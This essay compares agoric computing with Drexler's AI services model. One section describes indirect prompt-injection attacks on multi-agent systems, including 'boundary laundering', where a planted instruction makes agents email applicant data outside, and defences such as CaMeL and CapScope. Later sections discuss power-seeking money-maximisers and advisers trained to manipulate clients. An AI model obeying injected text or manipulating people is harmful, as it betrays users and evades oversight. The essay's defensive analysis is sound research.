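# What Drexler's comprehensive AI services model borrows from agoric design

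## Agoric systems, AI services and the evidence that they are linked

Agoric systems and comprehensive AI services are two proposals for building complex software out of many separate parts. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, wrote about the first with the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and the second alone. Miller and Drexler set out the idea of agoric systems in *Markets and Computation* (1988), where they proposed that programs should own, buy and sell the resources of the computers they run on. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that advanced AI could consist of a growing stock of services, each performing some task for someone, rather than one artificial mind.

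Agoric systems and comprehensive AI services both have specialised parts, boundaries between them, and ways for one part to use another. Because the two designs are similar and share an author, some readers think the later one developed from the earlier. They may be right, but the evidence for this is weaker than the similarity suggests.

### Agoric systems

The word "agoric" comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler define an agoric system as software that uses market mechanisms, built on foundations that let its objects encapsulate and communicate information, access and resources. An object here is any piece of software that acts behind a boundary and communicates with other objects by sending messages. It can be a few lines in a larger program or a large running process such as a database, and it can be written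 in any programming language.

Encapsulating information ensures that no object can read or tamper with the contents of another. Objects exchange information by mutual consent. Access, the right to communicate with a given object, likewise passes from one holder to another only if both agree. Encapsulating resources makes each object responsible for the cost of its own activity, and communicating them lets objects trade processor time and storage.

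Miller and Drexler sketch one way such a market might run. The owners of the machine's resources charge objects for using them. An object passes its costs on to whichever object it serves, and may add a royalty, which is its profit. The object it serves does the same, and so on until the bill reaches the human user. Suppose a database pays 5 units for storage and processor time and adds a royalty of 1. An object that compiles reports then pays 6 for its lookup, spends 3 on processor time, adds a royalty of 1 and charges the user 10. The owners of the hardware receive 8 units and the owners of the software receive 2. If the user owns all of it, the currency circulates inside the system. This takes some computing effort, but Miller and Drexler hope it yields information that helps to coordinate the work.

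The case for agoric design rests on an analogy with economic planning. Early programs were small enough for one person to manage. As they grew, one part would modify shared data in ways that another part's programmer had not expected, causing bugs. Object-oriented programming solved this by giving each object a private space for its data, and Miller and Drexler write that computer science had thus "reinvented the notion of property rights." But these rights covered only data. A systems programmer still wrote one general rule for allocating processor time and memory, and no general rule can account for how much a particular task matters at a particular moment. Thousands of programmers each hold part of that knowledge.

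Miller and Drexler take their remedy from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices let people act on knowledge that no single person has. The price of an input reflects demand for it across the rest of the system. An object that sells its product for more than its inputs cost is therefore adding value, as measured by those prices, and it can do this without knowing anything about the system as a whole. Miller and Drexler remark that there is no moral argument for the freedom of simple programs, so better allocation has to justify that freedom. Because negotiation and accounting also use resources, they expected some parts of a largely market-based system to be centrally directed.

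Miller and Drexler's paper is about open systems, meaning software that spreads across many computers, keeps evolving, and serves different owners with different goals. Software authors would earn royalties from strangers, and users would shape the software by what they chose to buy. Miller and Drexler also expected large agoric systems to further the goal of artificial intelligence, so AI was already part of their plan in 1988, if not the centre of it.

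### Comprehensive AI services

By 2019 Drexler was addressing a different problem, the prospect of an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that such an explosion would follow. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explored the dangers at length. In the version Drexler opposes, a single system improves itself until it far surpasses human ability. Researchers call this system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent and usually model it as a utility maximiser. Such an agent assigns a number to every possible outcome, weights each number by how probable a given action makes that outcome, and takes the action with the largest total. If its goals extend into the indefinite future, it has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever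 those goals are.

Drexler begins with the behaviour people want and asks what could supply it. He defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. The description of a service covers what it does and leaves open how it works inside. Language translation is his standard example. Since no single service has general intelligence, he redefines it as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he treats that ability as one more service, that of developing new services. He calls the whole expanding set comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and says he intends the "C" to be as broad as the "G" in AGI.

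Drexler argues that the set of services can grow without a self-improving agent. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that nobody has yet automated are human tasks, so people will be able to automate all of AI research in the same way. This gives the same feedback that Good described, but through a laboratory's tools rather than a machine that rewrites itself. None of the jobs Drexler lists, which include devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, requires a system that can do everything. Automated research could produce AGI agents, but they have no natural place among its components.

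Drexler argues from decision theory that even a large collection of services need not amount to an agent. A single service can count as rational in the technical sense, because the standard conditions only rule out inconsistent choices, and a system that acts once cannot be inconsistent. But there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of several agents into one, and a group of rational agents need not maximise anything. A client can also consult one service and then its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single entity.

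The argument from automation shows that research can be automated in pieces, but not that people will leave it in pieces. Drexler largely concedes this. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. He therefore offers the model both as a description of how AI development already proceeds and as advice to keep it that way.

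The two works answer different questions. Miller and Drexler asked how programs should share machines when nobody can know all the trade-offs. Drexler later asked whether very capable AI has to be a single agent. If the 1988 paper has a main target, it is the central planner, who knows too little. Drexler's concern in 2019 was how a single agent, which may know a great deal, would use that knowledge.

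### The evidence of descent

In February 2019, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the vision in Drexler's report "seems built on" the agoric vision of Drexler and Miller, and that Miller had also built on the agoric vision in his work on computer security. The remark follows several quotations from the report in a blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which is mostly about how large each service is likely to be. Hanson cited no letter, interview or footnote in support. An admirer of agoric computing replied online that Hanson's post had reminded them that Drexler was one of its authors, but this reply adds no evidence beyond the shared authorship.

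The byline establishes that Drexler knew the agoric ideas thoroughly, so nobody has to explain how they could have reached him. Whether he used them is a separate question, and there Hanson relies on resemblance.

In the last passage that Hanson quotes before making his claim, Drexler compares services to established concepts in software development: separation of concerns, abstraction, encapsulation, modularity, and client/server architectures, in which one program requests work and another performs it. Hanson then describes the agoric vision as a fine-grained breakdown into modules that provide services "with separate resources and property rights." The quoted passage resembles this vision in its modules and services, but it doesn't mention resources or property rights.

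They are hard to find elsewhere in the report too. Drexler never uses the words "agoric" or "price" in the preface or the first thirty-one of the forty numbered sections, and no heading in the remaining sections contains them. "Market" appears twice, once in a remark that markets and battlefields both reward quick reactions and once in a warning about systems that seduce their users to gain market share. Neither passage concerns how services might divide up computing resources.

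Drexler does use market-like ideas without the agoric vocabulary. He writes that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing value through competitive services, and he calls the global economy a prototype of a diffuse intelligent system. He also describes training algorithms as competing for the approval of developers, who keep some and discard others. These passages would fit in the 1988 paper, but anyone who knows some economics might also write them.

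Drexler cites nobody in the two passages where he explains his debt to software engineering. In his preface he warns readers not to make much of such gaps, since he had "made little effort to assign proper scholarly credit to ideas" and preferred to treat natural or familiar concepts as common knowledge with uncited antecedents. An idea he had helped to work out three decades earlier would presumably have felt very familiar. But at several points he refers readers to his own 2015 technical report, which he describes as an earlier and deeper treatment of some of the same topics, so he did name a direct forerunner when he saw one. This counts a little against deliberate borrowing from the agoric work, but hardly at all against an influence he had stopped noticing.

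The preface also points to a more immediate origin. Drexler wrote the text as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people who worked on AI safety. Much of it answers particular claims in Bostrom's book, so he was applying any ideas he carried over from the 1980s to a debate that others had started.

Agoric computing is not the only one of Drexler's earlier ideas that may have influenced CAIS. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Peter McCluskey, another commentator on the report, who compares CAIS with Drexler's work on nanotechnology. People worried early on about tiny robots that copy themselves. Drexler's nanofactories removed the "self-" from self-replication by making production a decentralised process that looked more like existing factories. McCluskey observes that CAIS removes the "self-" from recursive self-improvement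 in much the same way. The parallel is a good one, and it covers something the market analogy leaves out, the separation between systems that develop services and systems that provide them. If the report does draw on Drexler's earlier work, different parts of it may well draw on different ideas.

The main alternative to descent is that the two proposals may be similar because both resemble ordinary software engineering. Each text supports this reading. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler say that their rules for information and access correspond to traditional object-oriented practice, and they present the extension to computational resources as the new step. Writing on AI services, Drexler calls modern software services a model for how complex information services emerge and evolve. A writer who didn't know the agoric work could have started from the same engineering practice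 and arrived at specialised services with defined interfaces.

Software engineering alone can explain the technical features that the two designs share, which are boundaries, clients and a division of labour. Ownership, trade and prices would have been better evidence that the services model borrowed from the 1988 agoric papers, because textbooks on modular programming don't teach them. However, the services model lacks all three.

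It doesn't so easily account for a shared attitude. Miller and Drexler accused defenders of central planning of a "creationist fallacy," the assumption that a coherent result requires a guiding plan. Three decades later, Drexler warned against attributing a will to a diffuse system of services, and compared the mistake to attributing one to an ecosystem or an economy. In both places he resists inferring a single mind from an orderly whole. This seems the best evidence in the texts that the later model descends from the earlier work, although many economists share the attitude and it need not have come from one paper.

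Even here, the two works treat undesigned order differently. *Markets and Computation* looked forward to orderly systems beyond any individual's ability "to plan, implement, or understand." In 2019, Drexler wanted components that people could test and inspect, and he listed unplanned agent-like behaviour among the hazards.

Agoric design probably had some influence on the AI services model, since Drexler worked on both, but neither the citations nor Hanson's comparison shows that it did. The two would probably share most of their common vocabulary even without that influence.

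### A test for each shared notion

Arguing about ancestry in general won't get much further than this. It is more useful to compare the apparently shared ideas one at a time, asking whether each idea is the same in both designs or only has the same name, whether it serves the same purpose, and whether the authors defend it for the same reason.

If the answer to each question is yes, and ordinary software engineering lacks the notion, that is real evidence of descent. A match in the notion alone is to be expected from ordinary software engineering. The third question matters even to readers who don't care who borrowed what, because Miller and Drexler defended their design as a whole, including its prices. An argument that depended on prices cannot support a part of the design once the prices are removed. Drexler would then need a new argument, which may or may not be good. The same applies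 to the "open agencies" he described in 2023, in which separate systems propose, evaluate and carry out plans.

The idea of a client shows how the test works. In the agoric market, every object serves either another object or the user directly, so a chain of clients leads back to a person. Drexler's 2019 model has the same chain, because a high-level service uses narrower ones and is therefore both server and client. The idea passes the first question, but it could just as well have come from client/server software.

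The chain has a different function in each model. In *Markets and Computation*, it carries payments, which pass costs along to the user and give each object feedback on whether its product is worth what it consumes. In CAIS, it carries requests, which give each task a purpose from outside the system performing it. Drexler notes that an autonomous system might serve no external client, and says it would then be better described in terms of goals and utility functions than services.

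Miller and Drexler wanted systems to have clients because what clients pay for shows which work is worth doing. Drexler's reason in 2019 is that a system that works for a client need not have large aims of its own. This second reason does not depend on the first, but it leaves a gap that a market would partly fill. When two clients with legitimate purposes want the same scarce machine, their purposes do not settle who gets it, but in an agoric system the price does.

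## Encapsulation: what each design hides, and from whom

Agoric systems and Drexler's AI services both depend on encapsulation, the separation of a component's internals from its outward behaviour. In an agoric system, encapsulation mainly protects a component from other software, while in Drexler's model it mainly helps people who need to predict and limit a component whose internals they cannot read.

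### Information, access and resources

In *Markets and Computation*, objects encapsulate three things, of which information was the most familiar. Programmers in 1988 already hid it, because a module is easier to design and change when nothing else depends on its internals. Miller and Drexler wanted information to be protected while programs were running, against other programs whose owners might gain by cheating. If one object could read another's contents, it could steal the code or data that the other sold, and few people would profit from writing valuable software. If objects could alter each other's contents, none could rely on how another would behave, or even on its own future behaviour.

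To control access, the right to send messages to a given object, Miller and Drexler rely on capability security, a common scheme in operating-system design. Under this scheme, object A can gain access to object B in only three ways:

- A's creator already had access to B and gave it to A at the start.
- An object with access to B passed it to A in a message.
- A created B.

An object cannot send messages to another object just by knowing its name. Suppose an accounting program has access to a payroll database and also uses a spell-checker. The spell-checker cannot query the database unless the accounting program, or something else with access, passes that access on. Without this rule, every object would have to check whether each message came from a legitimate sender, and Miller and Drexler thought this would be too much overhead for small objects. With it, a simple object can treat its messages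 as legitimate because its creator can ensure that only trusted parties have access to it.

The protection has to lie underneath the programs it restrains. Miller and Drexler argue that an interpreter for a secure language, if written in an insecure one, protects the programs it runs only from one another. A program written directly in the insecure language can ignore the interpreter and wreck them all. Most programming languages can compute the same functions, but security depends on what programs cannot do, and adding a layer on top takes no abilities away from the programs below.

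A round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn, breaks the encapsulation of resources. With four processes, each gets 25% of the processor. If one of them starts four more, there are eight, and each gets 12.5%. The process that multiplied and its offspring now have 62.5% between them, while the other three have each lost half their time without agreeing to it. Miller and Drexler compare the processor under such a scheduler to a commons, which users with differing interests will overuse. If processes own their time slices, a process that wants to multiply must buy more or divide what it has, and an inefficient object burdens only itself and its customers.

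Support for owning and trading processor time was the least developed part of Miller and Drexler's agoric proposal. They knew of an operating-system design that provided it, but that design did not yet suit networks of computers. They found no programming language for open systems that provided it satisfactorily.

### Property rights for programs

The claim that object-oriented programming had reinvented property rights adapts a 1960 passage by Hayek. He wrote that the law gives each person a known range within which they can decide how to act, so that people can make full use of their knowledge and predict the consequences of their actions. Miller and Drexler rewrite the passage with objects in place of people and encapsulation in place of law. A programmer who knows that only one module can alter a table of customers can work out what will happen to the table by reading that module.

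The comparison between encapsulation and property is a good one, but it covers only part of what property does. Property also lets people keep what their efforts produce, which gives them a reason to produce it. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that by 1988 programmers had used encapsulation only for protection, and they expected agoric systems to add the incentives. The protection encapsulation provides is stronger than the law's, since a court can only punish trespassers, whereas a programming language can make the trespass impossible.

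The analogy also fits processor time better than information. Only one process can use a given time slice, so an object that sells it gives it up, whereas an object that sells information still has it, and the buyer may pass on copies. Miller and Drexler note that information, unlike physical stock, does not run out. Encapsulation can protect information an object has not yet sent, but by itself it does not control what the recipient does with information once it is sent.

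### Boundaries around systems that nobody can read

Drexler separates what a service does from how it works, following what Miller and Drexler had called the conventional use of encapsulation, as an aid to design. The client doesn't need to know the inner workings, but that doesn't mean the client must be unable to find them out, or that the service has anything worth stealing.

The author of an ordinary program can usually read it, even if other programs cannot, but the developers of a neural network can look at every number in it without knowing what the numbers represent. Drexler thinks this may remain true. He argues that people can still know a good deal, from the outside, about what such a system lacks.

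A system can use only the information it receives in training or use, and whatever it can infer from that information. Inference has limits, and in Drexler's example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. The same limits apply to groups of components, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, even in a code that people cannot read.

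Developers can also limit resources. Training adjusts a system to score well on some measure, and developers can lower the score when the system uses more computation. Training then tends to remove skills that use computation without helping with the task. Drexler argues that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. Developers can set the penalty at whatever level gives them the system they want, even if it doesn't match the market price of computing.

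Several other controls work without developers understanding a system's internals. Developers can restore a system to a saved state after each job, so that it doesn't carry knowledge from one to the next. They can give it an efficient outside tool, such as a physical model, so that it has no reason to develop its own equivalent and they can see when it uses the tool. They can also watch which services it calls. A system that organises food production would be expected to consult services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help with making neurotoxins might set off an alarm.

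These controls differ in strength. Keeping information out works well if developers know what went in, but Drexler describes a familiar worst case in which a superintelligent system infers extensive knowledge of the world from very little. The pressure to save resources is an even weaker control. Drexler concedes that a trained system might perform unknown tasks, and claims only that these will not be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its objectives. An irrelevant and possibly dangerous skill could therefore survive if it used few resources.

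Hayek valued property partly because it helps people predict, and this is also a reason for the boundaries in both designs. In the agoric design, a programmer can predict what an object will do because outsiders cannot interfere with it. In the services model, outsiders can predict what a component is able to do because they controlled what went into it.

The limits on resources differ in a similar way. Drexler's limits cap what a system uses, while ownership in agoric design also guarantees an object the processor time it has bought, whatever other objects do. Two services that stay within their caps could still slow each other down on a crowded machine, so his boundaries would not solve the round-robin problem. A cap is enough for his purpose, which is to keep a system from having more capacity than its task requires.

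### A translator under both designs

Suppose a firm wants to translate a confidential contract from German into English. In an agoric system, the translator belongs to someone who hopes to earn royalties from it. Encapsulation prevents the firm from copying the translator and then refusing to pay. It also prevents the translator from reading any of the firm's files except the contract the firm sent. The translator pays for its own processor time, so its owner and customers bear the cost if it is slow.

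The contract may not stay confidential, because the translator can forward it to any object that its creator connected it to, and the firm has no say over those connections. Capability security makes it possible to run a translator with no outside connections, and the firm could insist on one. But the owner might refuse, since the owner may collect royalties through one of those connections.

In Drexler's model, the translator is a function that takes one string of text and returns another. Its developers train it on translated texts, penalise wasted computation, test it and release a fixed version. If that version stores nothing between jobs, it cannot reveal this contract to a later client. The boundary here restrains the translator, and Drexler's discussion of boundaries doesn't cover theft or tampering, although a company that had spent heavily on training a translator would presumably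 worry about both.

The agoric rules would not help the firm find out what else the translator can do. Drexler's limits would, but they do not determine which other programs may use or alter the translator. A firm with a confidential contract would want both protections, and neither design rules out the other.

### Knowledge that developers cannot divide

Translation is also a hard case for limits on information. A good translator needs knowledge of sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives, so developers cannot make it safe by withholding that knowledge. They also cannot easily divide the knowledge into compartments, because a module that translates texts on the history of chemistry will do better if it can draw on modules trained in chemistry, and those will do better if they can draw on mathematics. Drexler expects the best divisions to be soft ones that developers choose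 for efficiency, not to restrict what any part can do.

Drexler therefore limits the translation system's task without limiting its knowledge. Training rewards the system only for producing good translations with few resources, so it uses its knowledge of chemistry only to translate. Developers don't need a formal definition of translation, because the examples and the scoring define the task well enough. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He also warns that equally broad knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that pursued profit without constraint.

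This answer was reasonable for the translation systems of 2016 and 2017, which developers trained only to translate. It is less convincing for the large language models that companies now train to converse, write programs, translate and do much more. Such a model still has its other skills when it translates a contract. Developers could train a small translator to imitate the large model, which is close to one of the methods Drexler lists, but they might lose some quality. If they use the large model itself, they have to rely mostly on controlling what it can access.

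### Capability security for language-model agents

Drexler offers less on controlling what a system can access than on controlling its information or resources. He suggests in one sentence that people might restrict the range of tasks for which a system can obtain services, but he doesn't explain how. The agoric work had a mechanism for this, called capability security.

The report cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that uses capabilities, but Drexler cites it for its developers' mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. He cites it once in reply to Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent system might have a "hacking superpower", saying that practical operating systems can already provide provable security. He cites it again in a survey of ways to combine neural networks with conventional programs, where he says that better automated theorem proving could help people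 build provably correct software. He mentions capabilities in neither place, so the citations are poor evidence that he carried the idea over from 1988.

Other researchers have since applied capabilities to agents built on language models. These agents read web pages, emails and files, and can send messages or run commands. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent carries them out with the user's powers. Developers can train or instruct a model to ignore such text, but this only makes the attack less likely to work. This roughly parallels Miller and Drexler's point about interpreters, because a model that has been warned can still send messages.

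CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, enforces restrictions from outside the model. One language model sees the user's request but not the untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry out the request. Another model reads the untrusted material and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against a set of policies. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's capabilities are labels on pieces of data that record where each piece came from and who may read it. This differs from the 1988 sense of the word, in which one object's reference to another is also its permission to contact it.

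*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Those tests involve a single agent, but a services model needs many components that call one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that the protection has a gap in such systems.

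Researchers connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One searched a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of some job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their original plans, but the coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the Slack message and then the email.

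Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, no such hierarchy of two or more agents can guarantee that untrusted data will leave its overall plan unchanged, even if each agent can guarantee this for itself.

The result exposes a weakness in the argument that simple objects can trust their messages when only legitimate senders can reach them. The coordinator was a legitimate sender, but the text it forwarded contained the attack. A conventional program can keep data separate from instructions, but a language model may treat any text as an instruction. Even Drexler's translator, which has no tools, could pass on an attack by translating it accurately.

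Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the gap by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their own multi-agent tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The gap therefore made little difference on average, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The fix also made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

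In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested a design closer to a division into services. Their system, CapScope, has four agents repair a faulty program: one coordinates, one runs tests, one edits the code and one verifies the result. Before any agent reads the project's files, CapScope uses the user's request and the file names to set the maximum authority for the whole task. Each agent then receives only part of that authority. The agent that runs the tests cannot edit source code, so an instruction hidden in the test results cannot make it add a backdoor to that code.

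Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three looser arrangements, using the same four roles and 75 runs for each.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One general policy for all agents | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy fitted to the task, for all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
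| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fall from 33 to 3 matters most for the services model. A shared policy has to allow everything any agent needs, including source code edits, so the test runner can make those edits too. Separate permissions remove that problem, even though all four agents ran on the same language model and had the same general knowledge. This is a partial answer to the hard case, because developers who cannot divide a model's knowledge can still give each copy different permissions.

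CapScope did not make the model much better at resisting injected instructions. The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and Bouras and colleagues attribute part of the extra time to repeated attempts after a refusal. In two of the seven failed repairs, the ceiling had left out a permission the repair needed. The tests covered five small Python programs and one language model, so the slowdown and the rate of failed repairs could be greater on larger projects. CapScope also cannot stop an agent from misusing a permission it has, which is the kind of harm a badly chosen division of labour would allow.

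Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not strictly a capability system. Its agents still refer to files by name, and the system checks each request against a separate table before allowing it. They credit the underlying ideas to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn's 1966 work and a later paper by Miller and Jonathan Shapiro. Agoric design may therefore be linked to this research through Miller's work on security, but the idea of a capability is much older than the agoric papers.

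Some newer designs combine access permissions with resource limits. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes unforgeable permissions that each cover one tool, restrict how an agent may use it and expire after a set time. In *AgentCap* (2026), permissions also carry a budget, and an agent that delegates work cannot pass on a larger budget or a longer lifetime than its own. These budgets are still caps, and *AgentCap* ties each permission to the session and line of delegation it came from. An agent therefore cannot sell its unused budget to an unrelated agent, whereas an agoric object could.

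## Bounded tasks in place of profit-seeking

An agoric object that needs only half its processor time gains by selling the rest, because it keeps the proceeds. In *Markets and Computation*, objects give up a resource if and only if doing so is expected to raise their net revenue (earnings minus spending). A service in Drexler's 2019 model receives a task, returns a result without earning revenue, and can then stop.

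### What keeps a component running

Seeking revenue takes very little intelligence. Miller and Drexler point to laboratory experiments with double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. The human traders could only make and accept bids for abstract tokens and knew nothing of each other's preferences, yet prices quickly approached the levels that are optimal in economic theory. Spencer Star achieved comparable efficiency with programs that followed simple decision rules. Miller and Drexler add that the purpose of revenue incentives "is not to make software sweat" but to guide its choices.

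Revenue also determines which objects last. An object that nobody pays for cannot pay rent on its memory, so the system evicts it. Business agents are objects that handle bidding, negotiation and the choice of suppliers for other objects. Miller and Drexler expect competition to eliminate many of the objects that choose poor agents. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, presents this selection as a merit of markets because it should encourage useful and efficient objects to evolve.

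Drexler later wrote that evolved organisms have to exist continuously and modify themselves, but engineered systems don't have to do either and can be copied by downloading a file. An operator can start a translation system when a document arrives and shut it down afterwards without losing anything, because the file remains.

A copy doesn't need to run for long to improve, either. If N self-driving cars send their records to a central developer, the developer gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need. The developer can also test the improved software before releasing it. Drexler argues that cars that learned only from their own journeys could not compete. Central learning therefore removes a good practical reason to keep a particular copy running, which is that it has learned things the others haven't.

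### High ability without large goals

Many people who worried about superintelligence expected a sufficiently capable system to pursue large goals regardless of what its designers intended. This expectation came partly from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem assumes an agent that chooses between gambles and whose preferences meet a few conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle, so it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The other conditions govern how it treats mixtures of gambles.

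If an agent meets all the conditions, it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here *u* is the agent's utility function, and each *p* is the probability of the outcome *x* beside it. People have inferred that a highly capable system would be consistent, and so would act as a utility maximiser with far-reaching plans.

Drexler replies that the theorem does not specify what *u* contains. An agent that never acts satisfies the conditions. So does an agent that values all outcomes equally, because every choice it makes is as good as any other. If an agent acts only once and chooses tea over coffee, a function that assigns 1 to tea and 0 to coffee fits all of its behavior.

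These trivial cases can involve any amount of knowledge. Drexler's translator and a program that predicts what people will disapprove of are both fixed functions. More knowledge improves their output without giving them further goals. Drexler imagines a car that drives to a destination its passenger chose and steers using input from a superintelligent predictor of human disapproval.

The argument shows that consistency doesn't require large goals, but not that training will produce small ones. It is also weaker for systems that act many times, because a program that makes thousands of linked decisions can contradict itself and so doesn't automatically satisfy the conditions. If it is consistent, the important questions are which outcomes its choices favour and how far into the future those outcomes lie.

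### Why a bounded task gives little reason to seek power

Drexler addresses this with two ideas from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, including surviving and acquiring resources. People often combine the two into a warning that a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal and seize power to achieve it.

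Drexler combines them differently:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. It can therefore serve a task with limits on its scope and duration.
3. Survival and extra resources help a system only if its goals reach far enough for them to pay off.
4. For a bounded task, pursuing them wastes effort, and developers can train systems to avoid the waste.
5. Practical tasks, including the development of new services, are bounded or can be made so.
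6. Highly intelligent services could therefore do this work without a reason to seek power or survival.

The early steps are hard to dispute, since they claim only that such systems are possible. The third needs more care, because a goal with a narrow subject can still absorb unlimited effort. Drexler recalls the AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A task is bounded in the relevant sense only if it also has a deadline, a budget and a standard for good enough. Clients usually want the first two anyway, and Drexler says that services must finish without undue cost or delay.

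The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Drexler supports it by dividing the work of running a services economy into separate jobs that end: consulting users, configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading software. Even a project as broad as curing cancer consists of experiments, models, funding decisions and clinical trials, which different systems could carry out under human supervision. He makes an exception for goals that are explicitly about optimising the world, which are the ones that cause the trouble.

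Some tasks end quickly but still concern events in the world. Suppose an adviser recommends a plan that would be worth 100 to a client. An honest description would persuade the client half the time, and an exaggerated one 90% of the time. If developers train the adviser to produce results, honesty scores 50 on average and exaggeration scores 90, so training favours exaggeration. Drexler proposes scoring the result on the assumption that the client accepts the advice. Both descriptions then score 100, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

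An agoric adviser that earned a royalty each time a client followed its plan would again profit from exaggerating. Reputation would restrain it somewhat, and Miller and Drexler expected a market in information about reputations. But Drexler's scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, whereas a reputation system has to detect the exaggeration.

### Money-maximisers

Drexler warned in 2019 that people might well build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals in the world, such as money-maximisers, and that these would present "particularly difficult problems". Elsewhere he imagines a system with full access to the internet, trained by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could take a short position, betting that a price will fall, and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring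 the price down.

The agoric object of 1988 already had an open-ended goal, since no amount of revenue would satisfy its rule. Otherwise it differed greatly from Drexler's example. It was a simple program following fixed strategies, and much of the adaptation was to come from competition between objects. It posed little threat because it could find only a few legitimate ways to make money, and encapsulation ruled out some harmful ones, such as stealing another object's data or processor time.

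But Miller and Drexler did not expect objects to stay that simple. They wrote that objects would "initially" have to be much simpler than human traders, and they wanted computational markets to join the human economy. Another companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), considers how evolution might produce systems more competent than people can design directly. It compares biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, and concludes that a computational market is a promising basis for evolving such systems.

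An object that became very capable while keeping its revenue rule would closely fit Drexler's warning. The agoric protections would still stop it from stealing from other objects, but they would not protect a power grid outside the system or stop it from spreading false news in messages that people have agreed to receive. The same is true of a modern language model that takes the place of an agoric object and is told to earn what it can. Drexler was therefore right not to carry the revenue rule over to highly capable components, although without it a component has no local measure of whether its work is worth the resources it uses.

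### Selection without a goal

A firm can still profit from selling a service that has no revenue rule. Firms keep and copy the services that customers pay for, and this selection may favour services that behave as if they sought survival or resources.

Suppose a firm tests two equally good calendar assistants, and one happens to store appointments in a format that rival products cannot read. Its customers find it harder to leave, so more of them renew, and the firm bases the next version on that assistant. After several rounds, the product may be very difficult to replace, even though neither the firm nor the assistant planned for the assistant's survival.

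Drexler accepts that this kind of process can produce powerful agents. Evolution did so from lesser cognitive systems, including our own ancestors, and he calls the accidental emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) raised a similar worry about training. Developers might produce a good general reasoner by having it practise in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo practised Go against itself. This is a little like evolution, so it might produce agent-like drives. If agents were easier to produce this way than services, they might come first, perhaps without their designers recognising them as agents.

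Drexler argues that curiosity and imagination in training can produce broad skills without producing life goals, and that developers can then apply those skills to bounded tasks. He still thinks human-like learning in the world brings unique risks.

Drexler answers the wider objection by saying that a system of services will show the tendencies Bostrom described, but as tropisms. In biology, a tropism is a directional response, such as a plant's growth towards light. He uses the word for system-wide tendencies that come from local incentives, without any agent planning them.

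| Subgoal | Why an agent with distant goals would pursue it | How it arises among services |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It has to exist to act later | Self-driving cars avoid crashes, and useful software stays in use |
| Keeping goals intact | It has to keep a goal to achieve it | Security services prevent tampering but let owners replace the software |
| Greater intelligence | It could plan better | Separate research services develop more capable systems |
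| Better technology | It could do more | Competition drives many loosely connected research projects |
| More resources | It could do more | Services earn resources by being useful, or gain them by theft or fraud |

*Markets and Computation* gives an example of this, describing software speculators that pay to make popular programs run faster in return for a share of the savings. Some spend badly and lose their capital. Resources flow to the speculators whose rules suit the way people use the system, although no object needs to contain a description of that usage.

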